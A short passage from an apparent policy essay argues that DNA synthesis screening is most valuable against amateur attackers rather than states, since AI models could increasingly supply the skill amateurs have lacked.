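DNA screening, by contrast, is more useful against amateurs than against states, and it is probably the most valuable of these controls for its cost. States have had biological weapons programmes before and would not need to order DNA from a commercial provider, but they also have reason to fear retaliation and an epidemic that spreads to their own people. Amateurs who want mass casualties may fear neither. A lack of skill has mostly stopped them, but AI models could increasingly supply that skill. If so, the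 difficulty of getting the materials will have to stop more of them, and a provider that fills orders without checking will become more dangerous each year even if its sales don't grow.
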